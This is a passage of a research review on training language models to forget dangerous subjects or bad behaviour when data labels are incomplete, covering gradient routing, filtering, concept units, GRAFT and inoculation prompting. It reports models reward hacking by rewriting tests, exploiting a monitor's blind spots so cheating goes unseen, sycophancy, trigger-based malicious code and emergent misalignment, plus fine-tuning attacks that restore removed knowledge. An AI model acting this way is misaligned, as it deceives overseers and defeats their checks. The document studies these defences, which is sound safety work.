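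Two checks support the main result. The higher biology loss was spread over many tokens, so a few extreme values don't explain it. The researchers also found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with articles on the military and warfare as forget data. However, their models were too small to give useful scores on WMDP's questions, so all of this evidence comes from loss measurements. A model can predict biology text badly and still know particular facts that matter for misuse.

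### How quickly the biology comes back

Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text until their biology loss matched an unfiltered model's.

| Method | Steps to restore biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

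RMU had one-seventh the resistance of SGTM, as expected from the previous results on unlearning. The differences among the other three are small. SGTM's resistance could also come partly from its being a slightly worse model overall, since the attack would then have to improve it more. To check this, the researchers repeated the attack on filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general loss equalled SGTM's.

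SGTM then took about as many steps as the weak filter, so on this evidence it resists fine-tuning about as well as a filter does. Its biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, before the two curves met. The researchers suggest that SGTM removes some knowledge only superficially. That would also explain part of its lead in the biology row of the earlier table, since superficially removed knowledge raises the loss until an attacker starts fine-tuning.

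The token counts are hard to compare with those from other studies because large batches can use up a lot of text per step without speeding up learning in proportion. Each step of this attack used about 260,000 biology tokens, more than the 100,000 medical tokens that Glarou and Jaggi needed for their entire attack on a larger filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi list a comparison between their method and SGTM as future work.

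### Retraining the Wikipedia models

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) later used the same Wikipedia set-up for a different purpose in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models of the same size, using SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps and ordinary training before that. Wybitul also worked on the original gradient routing paper, so the group is not wholly independent.

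They measured how far apart the models' internal representations of different subjects were, without deleting the removable parameters. The more SGTM a model had received, the further its representations of biology were from those of general subjects, with the largest change between 40% and 60% of the steps.

Medicine, chemistry and environment articles also moved away from general ones, by about a quarter to a third as much. SGTM applied the same rules to both groups, so the labels can't explain the difference directly. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, because the neighbouring articles contain biology that was never labelled as biology. This result supports the reading of the Wikipedia table above, although a change in representations doesn't show which parameters hold the knowledge.

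The separation also made later unlearning more precise. The researchers applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to general subjects after the same increase in biology loss. With RMU and one other method, the damage to the most separated models was about a quarter of that to the ordinary model. With the third, the reduction was smaller and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. A developer could therefore use routing to prepare a model for unlearning as well as for ablation. The researchers didn't test whether combining routing with unlearning would remove biology that lacked labels.

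### Removing half the labels from GRAM's data

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on more realistic subjects. They compared it with filtering and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a trained model and learns a small correction to its weights. For an a × b weight matrix, the correction is the product of an a × r matrix and an r × b matrix, where r is small. In their 400-million-parameter model, the correction for a matrix with 5.9 million weights had only about 620,000 numbers.

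The LoRA comparison used a base model trained on ordinary text and a separate correction, called an adapter, trained afterward for each dangerous subject. Switching off an adapter leaves the base model, which was never trained on text labeled with that subject.

With complete labels, the three methods give similar results. The table shows compute-adjusted scores from the short-story experiment. A score of 1 matches ordinary training. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the text it is meant to forget.

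| Method | Ordinary topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA seems to have removed the most, but it also scored worse on ordinary topics. Dividing each method's score on removed topics by its score on ordinary ones gives 0.81 or 0.82 for GRAM, filtering and LoRA. MaxEnt removed less, and fine-tuning restored nearly all of what it had removed.

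GRAM's results differed from those of filtering and LoRA when Roland and colleagues removed half the labels. They used a 400-million-parameter model with modules for virology and the three other subjects mentioned earlier, which together made up about 1% of the data. For filtering and LoRA, they treated all unlabelled text as ordinary. With all four subjects switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. LoRA has the same weakness as filtering because its base model trains on the missed documents, and switching off the adapters can't undo that.

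General damage can't explain GRAM's lead, because GRAM scored 0.96 on ordinary text, close to filtering's 0.99. Dividing the scores as before gives about 0.63 for GRAM and 0.86 for filtering.

A score of 0.60 doesn't mean the model kept 60% of its knowledge of virology. A model can lower its loss on a virology paper a lot by knowing general English and the conventions of scientific writing, which any model learns from ordinary text. Each dangerous subject also made up only about 0.25% of the training data, so even the ordinary model had little chance to do much better than one that never saw the subject. Biology made up a much larger share of the Wikipedia data, which may partly explain why the scores for removed biology were so much lower there.

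GRAM needed the smaller modules described earlier for this test. The researchers also cut the core to 95% of the size of an ordinary block, so the core and four modules together are exactly as large as an ordinary block.

GRAM's training schedule also sampled labelled text on the dangerous subjects three or four times as often as its share of the data, so labelled documents probably made up at least three quarters of the dangerous text used in training. Developers could do the same in practice, but the result isn't equivalent to absorbing half of the dangerous text without that oversampling. However, the core was also trained on about half of the labelled dangerous batches, which a filter would have excluded, and GRAM still removed more than filtering did.

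The reference model, trained on data filtered with perfect labels, scored only 0.92 on ordinary text, lower than all three methods with half the labels. Roland and colleagues suggest that text on the dangerous subjects helps with ordinary subjects too. But models trained on data filtered with complete labels averaged 0.99 on ordinary text in their 800-million-parameter experiment, so the lower score remains unexplained. Small differences between these scores may therefore depend on details of the set-up, though GRAM's lead of 0.25 on the removed subjects is much larger.

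The half-label test measured the model only with every module off. It doesn't show how well the full model performs on virology when its virology module is an eighth of the usual size and half the virology papers have no label. It also gives a single score for ordinary text, so damage to performance on harmless biology, like the damage on Wikipedia's medical articles, would be hard to see.

Labelled data can also be scarce when no labels are missing. In another experiment on short stories, Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20 while keeping the total amount of text on them fixed, so each module had less to learn from. The modules still separated the topics, but less sharply, with the score on removed topics rising from about 0.65 to 0.74.

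Little is known about how these results change with scale. GRAM's runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters all used complete labels, and the researchers ran the half-label test at only one size. Anthropic also notes that the evaluations measure next-token prediction instead of performance on real tasks. A released model would go through fine-tuning to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that would strengthen or weaken the separation.

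### Labelling sources instead of subjects

A method developed at the same time as GRAM avoids topic labels during training. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) assign reserved neurons by document source, which a developer usually knows. They call the resulting models NULLs.

The main model has about a billion parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, with each of the 6 million articles treated as a separate source. Every layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and 8,000 others, called sinks. An article's title determines which 100 sinks are on while the model processes it. Two articles share an average of 1.25 sinks (100 × 100 / 8,000).

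No rule blocks the gradient to the shared neurons. They learn from every article, so updates from other articles keep disturbing what they store about a fact that appears in only one. The article's own sinks get much less interference and learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct. Facts that appear in many articles get reinforced in the shared neurons and stay there.

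The developer makes the model forget an article by switching off that article's sinks. In tests, this removed most facts found only in that article and preserved those it shared with others. The result closely matched a model retrained without the article. The researchers also trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. With that source switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them, whereas fine-tuning undid an ordinary unlearning method within 10 steps.

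The main attraction for a developer with incomplete labels is that they can switch off a dangerous document's source without retraining, even if someone discovers the document only after training. Filtered models don't allow this, and in GRAM the missed document has already updated the core.

NULLs do not protect against documents that nobody finds. Ghosal and colleagues aim to match a model retrained without the chosen sources, and that model would still learn from the missed ones. If a developer recognised 80 of 100 sources on a dangerous subject and switched them off, the result would at best match filtering with 80% recall.

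It could even be worse than filtering, because a fact repeated in all 100 sources would probably move into the shared neurons and stay there even if the developer switched off every source. Grouping the sources by subject before training would help, as it did with the Harry Potter books, but that again requires topic labels or good automatic clusters. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle requests that don't match a predefined source.

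Roland and colleagues say the main difference from GRAM, which limits how often dangerous text can update the shared parameters, is the missing gradient rule. Some indirect evidence suggests the rule matters for whole subjects. Shilov and colleagues tried a looser version of SGTM that resembles the method NULLs build on. On Wikipedia biology, it balanced forgetting and general ability less well than full SGTM or either filter.

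### Errors that follow a pattern

Both tests that deliberately withheld labels did so at random, which is the easiest case for absorption because the unlabelled data closely resembles the labelled data. Every unlabelled Spanish story resembled thousands of labelled ones and had been translated by the same language model. The labelled and unlabelled halves of GRAM's virology papers also came from the same collection.

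A classifier that misses nearly every lecture transcript or forum post makes errors that aren't random, and Roland and colleagues name the effect of such errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment comes closest to testing it, since its classifier consistently put some biology under medicine. But the biology test used articles that the same classifier had labelled as biology. Knowledge that appears only in articles labelled as medicine would hardly affect the biology score, so the experiment can't show whether SGTM removed it.

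Researchers could test this with the existing data by leaving every article about plants unlabelled, labelling the rest of biology as before, and measuring how well the ablated model predicts new articles about plants. The removable parameters might learn what plants share with animals, such as cells and genes. The labelled articles would contain no counterpart to the names of plant diseases, so the permanent parameters might learn those names almost as well as in ordinary training.

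## Can a model be taught named concepts when only some data carries concept labels?

GRAM sorted dangerous text into four subjects. Concept supervision divides a model much more finely by giving each named concept its own internal unit, which a person can read or switch off. Each unit needs its own labels, so there are more chances for labeling errors.

### A layer of named units

In the concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues, one part predicts the concepts and a second part predicts the answer from them alone. If both parts train together, the loss has two terms:

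loss = answer loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

Here λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the answer. For example, a simplified x-ray model might predict two yes-or-no concepts, bone spur and joint narrowing. For a knee with a bone spur but no narrowing, the model gives these concepts probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, so the concept losses are −log 0.8 = 0.22 and −log 0.7 = 0.36. If the model gives the correct grade a probability of 0.6, the answer loss is 0.51, and with λ = 1 the total is 1.09.

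The sum covers every concept for every example, so each x-ray needs a label for each concept. Koh and colleagues also used 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes each, or about 1.3 million labels.

A developer with incomplete labels could leave the terms for missing labels out of the loss. This works if the remaining labels include both "present" and "absent", but annotators of text often record only the concepts they notice. If every remaining label is "present", a unit that always outputs 1 has zero loss. Counting missing labels as "absent" prevents this but teaches the unit to ignore the concept wherever annotators tend to miss it, as in the earlier example of hazardous forum posts.

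### Units that carry more than their concept

The concept loss measures only how well a unit predicts its concept. Suppose the bone spur unit outputs 0.95 for younger patients with a spur and 0.90 for older ones. Both are close to the correct value of 1, but the difference gives the second part of the model information about the patient's age. This is called concept leakage. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for the birds, an output of 0.90 instead of 0.95 adds only about 0.0005 to the loss.

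Leakage makes the effect of switching off a unit less predictable. Setting the bone spur unit to zero would also remove the information about age, and small variations in other units might still reveal the bone spur. In a language model, some knowledge of virology could remain in the units for medicine or farming.

Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced predictions back to the input and found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. The labels can encourage this. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy bird labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got that label. The model can then predict the label correctly by recognising a crow, even if the photograph doesn't show the wings.

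One remedy is to train the two parts separately and give the second part the true labels, so that it never learns to use extra information in the units. On the bird data, separate training gave an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for joint training and 17.5% for an ordinary model without concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes another remedy, which also trains the model to predict each unit's value from its concept alone. Training would then penalize the difference between 0.90 and 0.95, because both patients have the same label.

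Both remedies assume that the labels are correct. If an annotator overlooks a bone spur, the second one penalises the unit for detecting it.

### What wrong concept labels do

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped a chosen share of the concept labels and trained models to identify 200 bird species. They then corrected all the concept values by hand to see how much accuracy recovered. The table gives accuracy in percent.

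| Labels flipped | Concepts | Species | Species, after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.4 | 95.7 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 |

Random label flips harmed the classifiers discussed earlier much less. A bottleneck model is more fragile partly because its answer depends on many concepts at once. With 112 concepts, 96.5% accuracy means about 4 mistakes per photograph, and 85.4% means about 16. Many bird species differ in only a few attributes, so 16 mistakes can easily lead the model to choose the wrong species.

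Random flips also do more damage to the labels of rare concepts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 birds have an orange beak. If 40% of the labels are flipped, 30 of those 50 birds keep the "orange beak" label, but 380 birds without an orange beak gain it. Only about 7% of the "orange beak" labels are then correct, so the model needs many more examples to learn the concept.

The damage was uneven. At 40% noise, accuracy was about 99% on most concepts but only 40% on a susceptible group that made up roughly 23% of all concepts. Park and colleagues defined this group as the concepts with above-average losses, which exaggerates the contrast. More worryingly, for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that mattered most for identification were all in this group.

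Correcting the concepts by hand didn't fully help because the second part of the model had also learned from incorrect values. At 40% noise, it gave important attributes too little weight and irrelevant ones too much. A developer who switches off a concept in such a model can't be sure the output will change as intended.

Park and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for parameters where small changes hardly affect the loss. It raised species accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 points at 20% noise and 1.0 point at 40%. Since the gain was largest with clean labels, the method seems to improve the model in general and do little about label noise specifically. On a second dataset, of animals, 20% noise lowered accuracy by only about four points, so the harm depends heavily on the task.

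### Routing one word to one number

Cloud and colleagues produced a steerable unit with almost no labelling. They trained a 303-million-parameter model on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the gradient pass through only the first number in the activations of layers 6 to 18. They trained normally on all other tokens.

After training, adding a single value to that number made the model write about California. Cloud and colleagues also checked which tokens the number was most closely aligned with in the model's output layer. The top ten were two forms of "California", the fragment "Californ", then "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas", "Florida", "Arizona", "Sacramento" and "Los". The researchers had routed only one of these ten tokens, so this looks like absorption of words that nobody had labelled.

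Five other states rank above Sacramento, California's capital, in the list, which suggests that the number doesn't stand for California alone. State names appear in similar sentences, so a model probably represents them similarly anyway, and routing one may also route the others.

This kind of spread can help or hurt a developer. Routing the name of one dangerous virus might also capture other virus names, including harmless ones, but miss a description of a laboratory procedure that names no virus. The output layer shows only which words the number promotes, so other numbers may still hold knowledge about California. A better test would set that number to zero and ask the model questions about the state.

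### Labels written by language models

Most concepts can't be labeled by searching for one word. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on both images and text have removed the need to label every example by hand in image research. Such a model can score how well a photograph matches a phrase like "black wings", and researchers can use the score in place of a label.

For text, Guide Labs used language models to label the pretraining corpus of Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, but the company has built the same concept layer into ordinary language models too. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's researchers describe how they made the labels:

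1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most of them a paragraph or so long. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, wrote short descriptive tags for each chunk.
2. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 topics. The researchers added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732 concepts.
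3. They trained a much smaller annotator on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks and ran it on all 11 billion chunks of the corpus.

The annotator labeled about 4,800 chunks for every chunk in its training set. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts from 1 to 5. Concepts derived from Mistral's tags averaged 3.50, and the annotator's predictions on new chunks averaged 2.94.

These ratings cover only the concepts that the annotator assigned, so they measure precision more than recall. Some omissions are unavoidable because the annotator can assign only a limited number of concepts to each chunk. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the finished model gives a chunk that has a known concept a higher detection score than one that lacks it 96.2% of the time. But the reference labels probably came from the same annotator, in which case the model scores higher when it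 repeats the annotator's omissions.

### From chunks to tokens

A chunk's label doesn't show which of its tokens express the concept. Steerling-8B gives every token a probability for each concept and combines them into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

chunk probability = 1 − product over tokens of (1 − token probability)

A single token with a probability of 0.9 brings the chunk's probability to 0.9, but 150 tokens with a probability of only 0.01 each bring it to 0.78. The labels therefore allow a unit to respond weakly to a whole paragraph without identifying the relevant words.

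Missing labels also lower a unit's value, just as correct "absent" labels would. This happens because the labels only mark concepts as present, but the loss that Ismail and colleagues give compares every known concept with either 1 or 0. If the annotator labels a random 60% of the chunks on a subject, the unit should settle at about 0.6 on a clear example, by the same calculation as for partial labelling earlier. If the annotator misses every forum post on the subject, the unit learns to output values near 0 on forum posts.

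### Where the unlabelled concepts go

No list of concepts covers everything a language model needs, so Steerling-8B also has about 101,000 units without names. Its concept layer splits the model's internal state at each token into three parts:

internal state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

The residual is whatever the first two parts miss. Including it makes the model more capable but weakens the guarantee of a true bottleneck. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that a person can't change one concept in isolation if information can also reach the answer by another route.

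Missed labels cause the unnamed units to learn knowledge that belongs to named concepts. The training target for these units is the internal state minus the contributions of the labelled concepts. If a virology chunk has no virology label, its virology content stays in the target, so the unnamed units learn to represent it.

Another term in the loss discourages the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information, but it detects only linear relationships. The overlap it measures rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. Guide Labs attributes the rise to heavier masking of the text and increasing use of the model's own concept predictions in place of the labels. Further training with a revised loss reduced the overlap by 19%.

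The unnamed units learn recognisable concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes units for British spelling, for typing errors and for the word "you" in six languages. An unnamed unit could also learn a dangerous subject that is missing from the list of named concepts. A developer could find and name that unit later, but suppressing the listed concepts would leave it active.

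Guide Labs says that over 84% of the model's output signal passes through the concept layer. That figure includes the unnamed units, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute.

Training a smaller model without the residual lowered its accuracy on a common-sense benchmark from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks. A developer might therefore train with the residual and remove it afterwards, though the model would still contain the unnamed units.

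### What switching off a concept does

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to set its unit to zero. In Steerling-8B, this works only if the residual isn't recalculated to make up the difference. Suppose the internal state is a single number, 10, made up of 3 from virology, 2 from other named concepts, 4 from unnamed ones and a residual of 1. If the developer sets the virology unit to zero and the model recalculates the residual as the remainder, the residual rises to 4 and the total is still 10. The developer has to hold the residual at its old value or remove it.

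Guide Labs uses a stronger method that pushes the model's internal state away from the concept in several layers and lowers the scores of words the concept makes more likely.

The company's detailed measurements are for the opposite operation, adding a concept. For 72 random concepts, a language model scored the generated text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on how well it read.

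| Model and method | Concept | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, concept requested in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining, concept added internally | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training, concept added internally | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts, mostly infrequent ones, never became active however strongly the researchers added them. The model had never seen such edits in training, so the researchers included them in the further training, using about 400 million tokens, each with a concept label, equal to 0.03% of the pretraining text in size. In a controlled comparison, including the edits raised text quality from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. Most of the gain in the concept score seems to have come from the rest of the further training.

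Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tested suppression on prompts about weapons, self-harm and other harmful subjects. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. But the company combined suppression with a second technique, which copies the pattern of concepts behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" onto the model's response. The result doesn't show how much each technique contributed to the drop. Guide Labs also acknowledges that it focused on safety and did less to check the effect on the model's broader abilities.

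Suppression leaves the knowledge in the model, as do the safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B's parameters, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the suppression.

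## What changes when the labels mark bad behaviour instead of dangerous topics?

The labels discussed so far mostly mark subjects, such as virology. Developers also want to keep models from learning bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or cheating on tests. A virology paper is about virology wherever it appears, but the same answer can be honest in one conversation and misleading in another.

### Why behaviour is harder to label

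Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Google model on conversations about arithmetic. In each one, a user suggested the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the response praised the user, confirmed the answer and worked through the calculation. The user was always right, so every response was correct, but the model learned sycophancy and also agreed with users who were wrong. No single conversation deserved a bad label, because the problem was the lack of corrections in the dataset as a whole.

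In other cases the bad examples exist but the labeller can't recognise them. Someone who doesn't know the facts can't spot a lie about them, and a reviewer may not notice that a long program cheats on its tests.

Reinforcement learning makes labelling harder still. The model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by editing the test a program is supposed to pass. A developer can use a classifier, called a monitor, to flag hacks and then lower their reward. But a hack the monitor misses still gets the full reward, so the model learns to use it more often. The monitor's misses can therefore multiply during training, whereas a filter's misses stay the same throughout pretraining.

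### When most episodes have no oversight

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on this problem with a very small network that moved around a 5 × 5 grid. The grid held a diamond, which the researchers wanted the agent to reach, and a ghost, both in random places. Each episode ended when the agent reached one of them or after 32 moves. The diamond's and ghost's squares each had a fixed probability of being overseen, and the reward function distinguished the diamond from the ghost only if the agent ended on an overseen square. The agent could always see which squares were overseen, so it could learn to behave well only there.

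They compared three ways to train it:

- **Gradient routing** used a network with a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs. An overseen episode updated only the expert for the square the agent had reached, and the gate learned to select that expert. Other episodes updated the network normally. After training, the researchers steered the agent with the diamond expert alone.
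- **Filtering** discarded every episode in which the reward function couldn't see what the agent had reached.
- **Naive training** used all the episodes. It gave a reward of −1 for reaching an overseen ghost and +1 for ending on any other diamond or ghost.

Naive training taught the agent to avoid overseen ghosts and seek nearby ones that had no oversight. Filtering failed no matter how long it ran. When the researchers gave the filter the same reduced amount of data but included the outcome of every episode, the agent eventually learned the task, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. A more likely cause is the kind of episode the filter discarded. With 10% oversight, neither square is overseen in 81% of grids (0.9 × 0.9), and the filter discards every success in those grids.

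Gradient routing achieved some success with only 1% oversight, and with 5% it did about as well as the other methods with 30%. However, the task is extremely simple, and the method works only if one expert can act sensibly without the other. The experiment also assigned oversight to squares at random, whereas human supervisors are more likely to miss bad behaviour on difficult tasks.

### Monitors with blind spots

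Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, using a method called GRAFT. The method freezes a trained model and adds two sets of new neurons, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Both are active while the model attempts its tasks. If a monitor flags an attempt, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise, it updates both. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

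The monitor never changes the reward, so hiding a hack from it earns the model no extra reward. The double strength keeps the total pressure to learn flagged hacks about the same as it would be without routing. Without it, routing would act as a weak penalty on those hacks. The model also trains on some tasks with only the retain adapter on, so that it still works after the deletion.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. It returned its solution along with the program that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by swapping in easier numbers. The monitor caught every test that always passes but missed the other two kinds of cheating.

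| Training method | Share of attempts with any hack |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Lower reward for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model never wrote a test that always passes. Instead, it removed the rule about the numbers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that this model didn't hack at all.

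Before the deletion, GRAFT's model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of its attempts, but the other hacks didn't spread. Ward and colleagues suggest that a model already earning full reward with one hack has little to gain from exploring others. So routing may have worked here because it left the detectable hack in place during training, and not because the forget adapter absorbed the undetectable ones. Their evidence for absorption is weak, since in exploratory tests the gradients separated less clearly between the adapters than in Shilov and colleagues' work.

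They also trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simpler tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor missed "indeed", so when the model was penalised for the words the monitor caught, it used "indeed" constantly. GRAFT suppressed all four words.

The researchers then made the monitor randomly miss some of the hacks it could detect, lowering its recall on them from 100% to 50%, 25% and 10%. GRAFT led to fewer hacks than the penalty at every recall level, though the model was often worse at the task. Changing which hacks the monitor could detect sometimes mattered more than these random misses. When the researchers swapped the visible and invisible words in an addition task, the model trained with GRAFT hacked about 60% of the time. GRAFT relies on what the forget adapter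 learns from visible hacks carrying over to the others, which isn't guaranteed.

The largest experiment fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming attempts, half of them hacks. Only a random fifth of the hacks were labelled, so 44% of the unlabelled attempts were hacks. On 99 new tasks with a prompt that asked for hacks, GRAFT's model never hacked. A model fine-tuned on perfectly filtered data hacked about 30% of the time, the same as before fine-tuning. The filtered data taught it no new hacks, but it could already program and follow instructions, which is enough to hack when asked. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods hacked less than about 5% of the time, and a model with the same adapters but no routing solved more tasks than GRAFT's. Each method had only one training run.

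Ward and colleagues varied how many hacks the monitor missed, but not how often it flagged honest work. If the monitor wrongly flagged an honest attempt, that attempt would train only the forget adapter, so the final model would learn nothing from it.

### Marking bad examples with tokens

A developer can also keep bad examples in the training data and mark them. One way is to start each document with a control token that identifies it as good or bad, then put the good token in front of every prompt once the model is in use. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) traces the use of control tokens in pretraining to work by Korbak and colleagues in 2023.

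The model learns what kind of text follows each token, so it also learns any marking errors. If 2% of the text marked as good is toxic, a model that reproduces its training data will produce toxic text about 2% of the time after the good token. Wrongly marking good text as bad should do less harm, because the model still learns from that text. But if all text in some dialect carries the bad token, the model may avoid that dialect.

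In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined a harmfulness tag with three other measures: they filtered web pages with a safety classifier, rewrote unsafe pages as safer ones, and added synthetic text that taught the model to refuse harmful requests and explained the moral reasons. When the model was in use, they steered it away from the kind of text that had carried the tag. Together, the four measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4% without lowering scores on general tasks. This result doesn't show how much the tag contributed.

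### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting marks bad examples in plain language. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out when the model is in use. The model can learn the behaviour as a response to the request instead of as a default.

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on Python programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added one of four instructions to the prompts, such as to write code that works only on that test. All the training examples were hacks, but the model could still learn correct syntax from them, and with two of the instructions it did better on ordinary prompts than before fine-tuning.

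In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest that the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. For example, if the hack were a single token and the request raised its probability from 0.01 to 0.5, its loss would fall from 4.6 to 0.7. This can't be the full explanation, because Wichers and colleagues' instructions worked even though none of them made the starting model hack.

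The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In the arithmetic experiment, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced sycophancy much more than telling it to "respond" as if it was correct.

A developer can add the same request to every example, so they need to know what the bad behaviour is but not which examples show it. When half of the Python programs were correct and every program came with the request, models trained with any of its four wordings did better than the starting model. Wichers and colleagues also added requests to data with no bad behaviour and found no significant loss in task performance, although one model became worse at following instructions.

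Tan and colleagues tested more directly what happens when the bad examples aren't identified. They trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. Without an intervention, the model learned to give malicious answers whenever it saw the trigger. They prevented most of this by telling the model, in every training example, that it was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token. They didn't have to name the trigger or find the insecure examples. An instruction that called the model malicious without mentioning a trigger worked much less well.

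### When the marks are wrong

If every training prompt requests the bad behaviour, the model never sees good behaviour without that request. To address this, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, built six datasets in which most answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as French text in capital letters. They gave ordinary prompts to the 5% of answers without the unwanted trait and repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training examples. All other answers got a prompt that requested the unwanted trait. On average, this suppressed the unwanted trait better than requesting it in every prompt, and the models kept more of the wanted one.

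The researchers then introduced marking errors. The unwanted trait appeared much more often under ordinary prompts when they mixed bad answers in with the supposedly clean ones. Mixing clean answers in with the marked ones made little difference under ordinary prompts, and it weakened the trait even when a prompt asked for it.

Repetition probably explains part of the imbalance. The clean 5% fills 25% of the training positions, while the other 95% fills 75%. A bad answer among the clean ones therefore appears about six times as often as a marked one:

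(25 / 5) / (75 / 95) ≈ 6.3

As with SGTM, where a wrong retain label does more harm than a missing one, a developer who is unsure about an example shouldn't treat it as clean. Dymkiewicz and colleagues point out that their labelling errors were random, while a real classifier might consistently miss subtle cases. A classifier for sycophancy, for instance, could leave a lot of polite flattery in the clean set, and the model would learn it as its normal way of speaking.

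Inoculation also leaves the bad behaviour in the model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites earlier findings that statements resembling the training request can bring the behaviour back, even when they mean the opposite, and that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues likewise found that, on the number task, inoculation reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it when every prompt allowed hacks. When only half of the prompts did, inoculation worked as well as GRAFT.

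### A quarantine token

An ordinary request can overlap with things users write. A new token avoids this, but Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless token in the training prompts didn't inoculate their model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a new token a meaning first. They took a model with 120 billion parameters and added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, called midtraining. In this stage, they trained it on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special quarantine mode but behave well otherwise.

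They then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations with harmful financial, medical or sports advice. Every conversation began with a prompt containing the quarantine token. Fine-tuning on such advice usually causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. The table shows how often the models misbehaved in tests that didn't use the token.

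| Model and test prompt | Risky advice | Other bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Without midtraining, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| With midtraining, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| With midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| With midtraining, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| With midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The method more than halved misbehaviour under an ordinary prompt, but including the word "quarantine" in the prompt brought nearly all of it back. Before the fine-tuning on harmful advice, none of these prompts produced more than 2% misbehaviour. The model seems to associate the behaviour with the general idea of a special mode, not only with the token.

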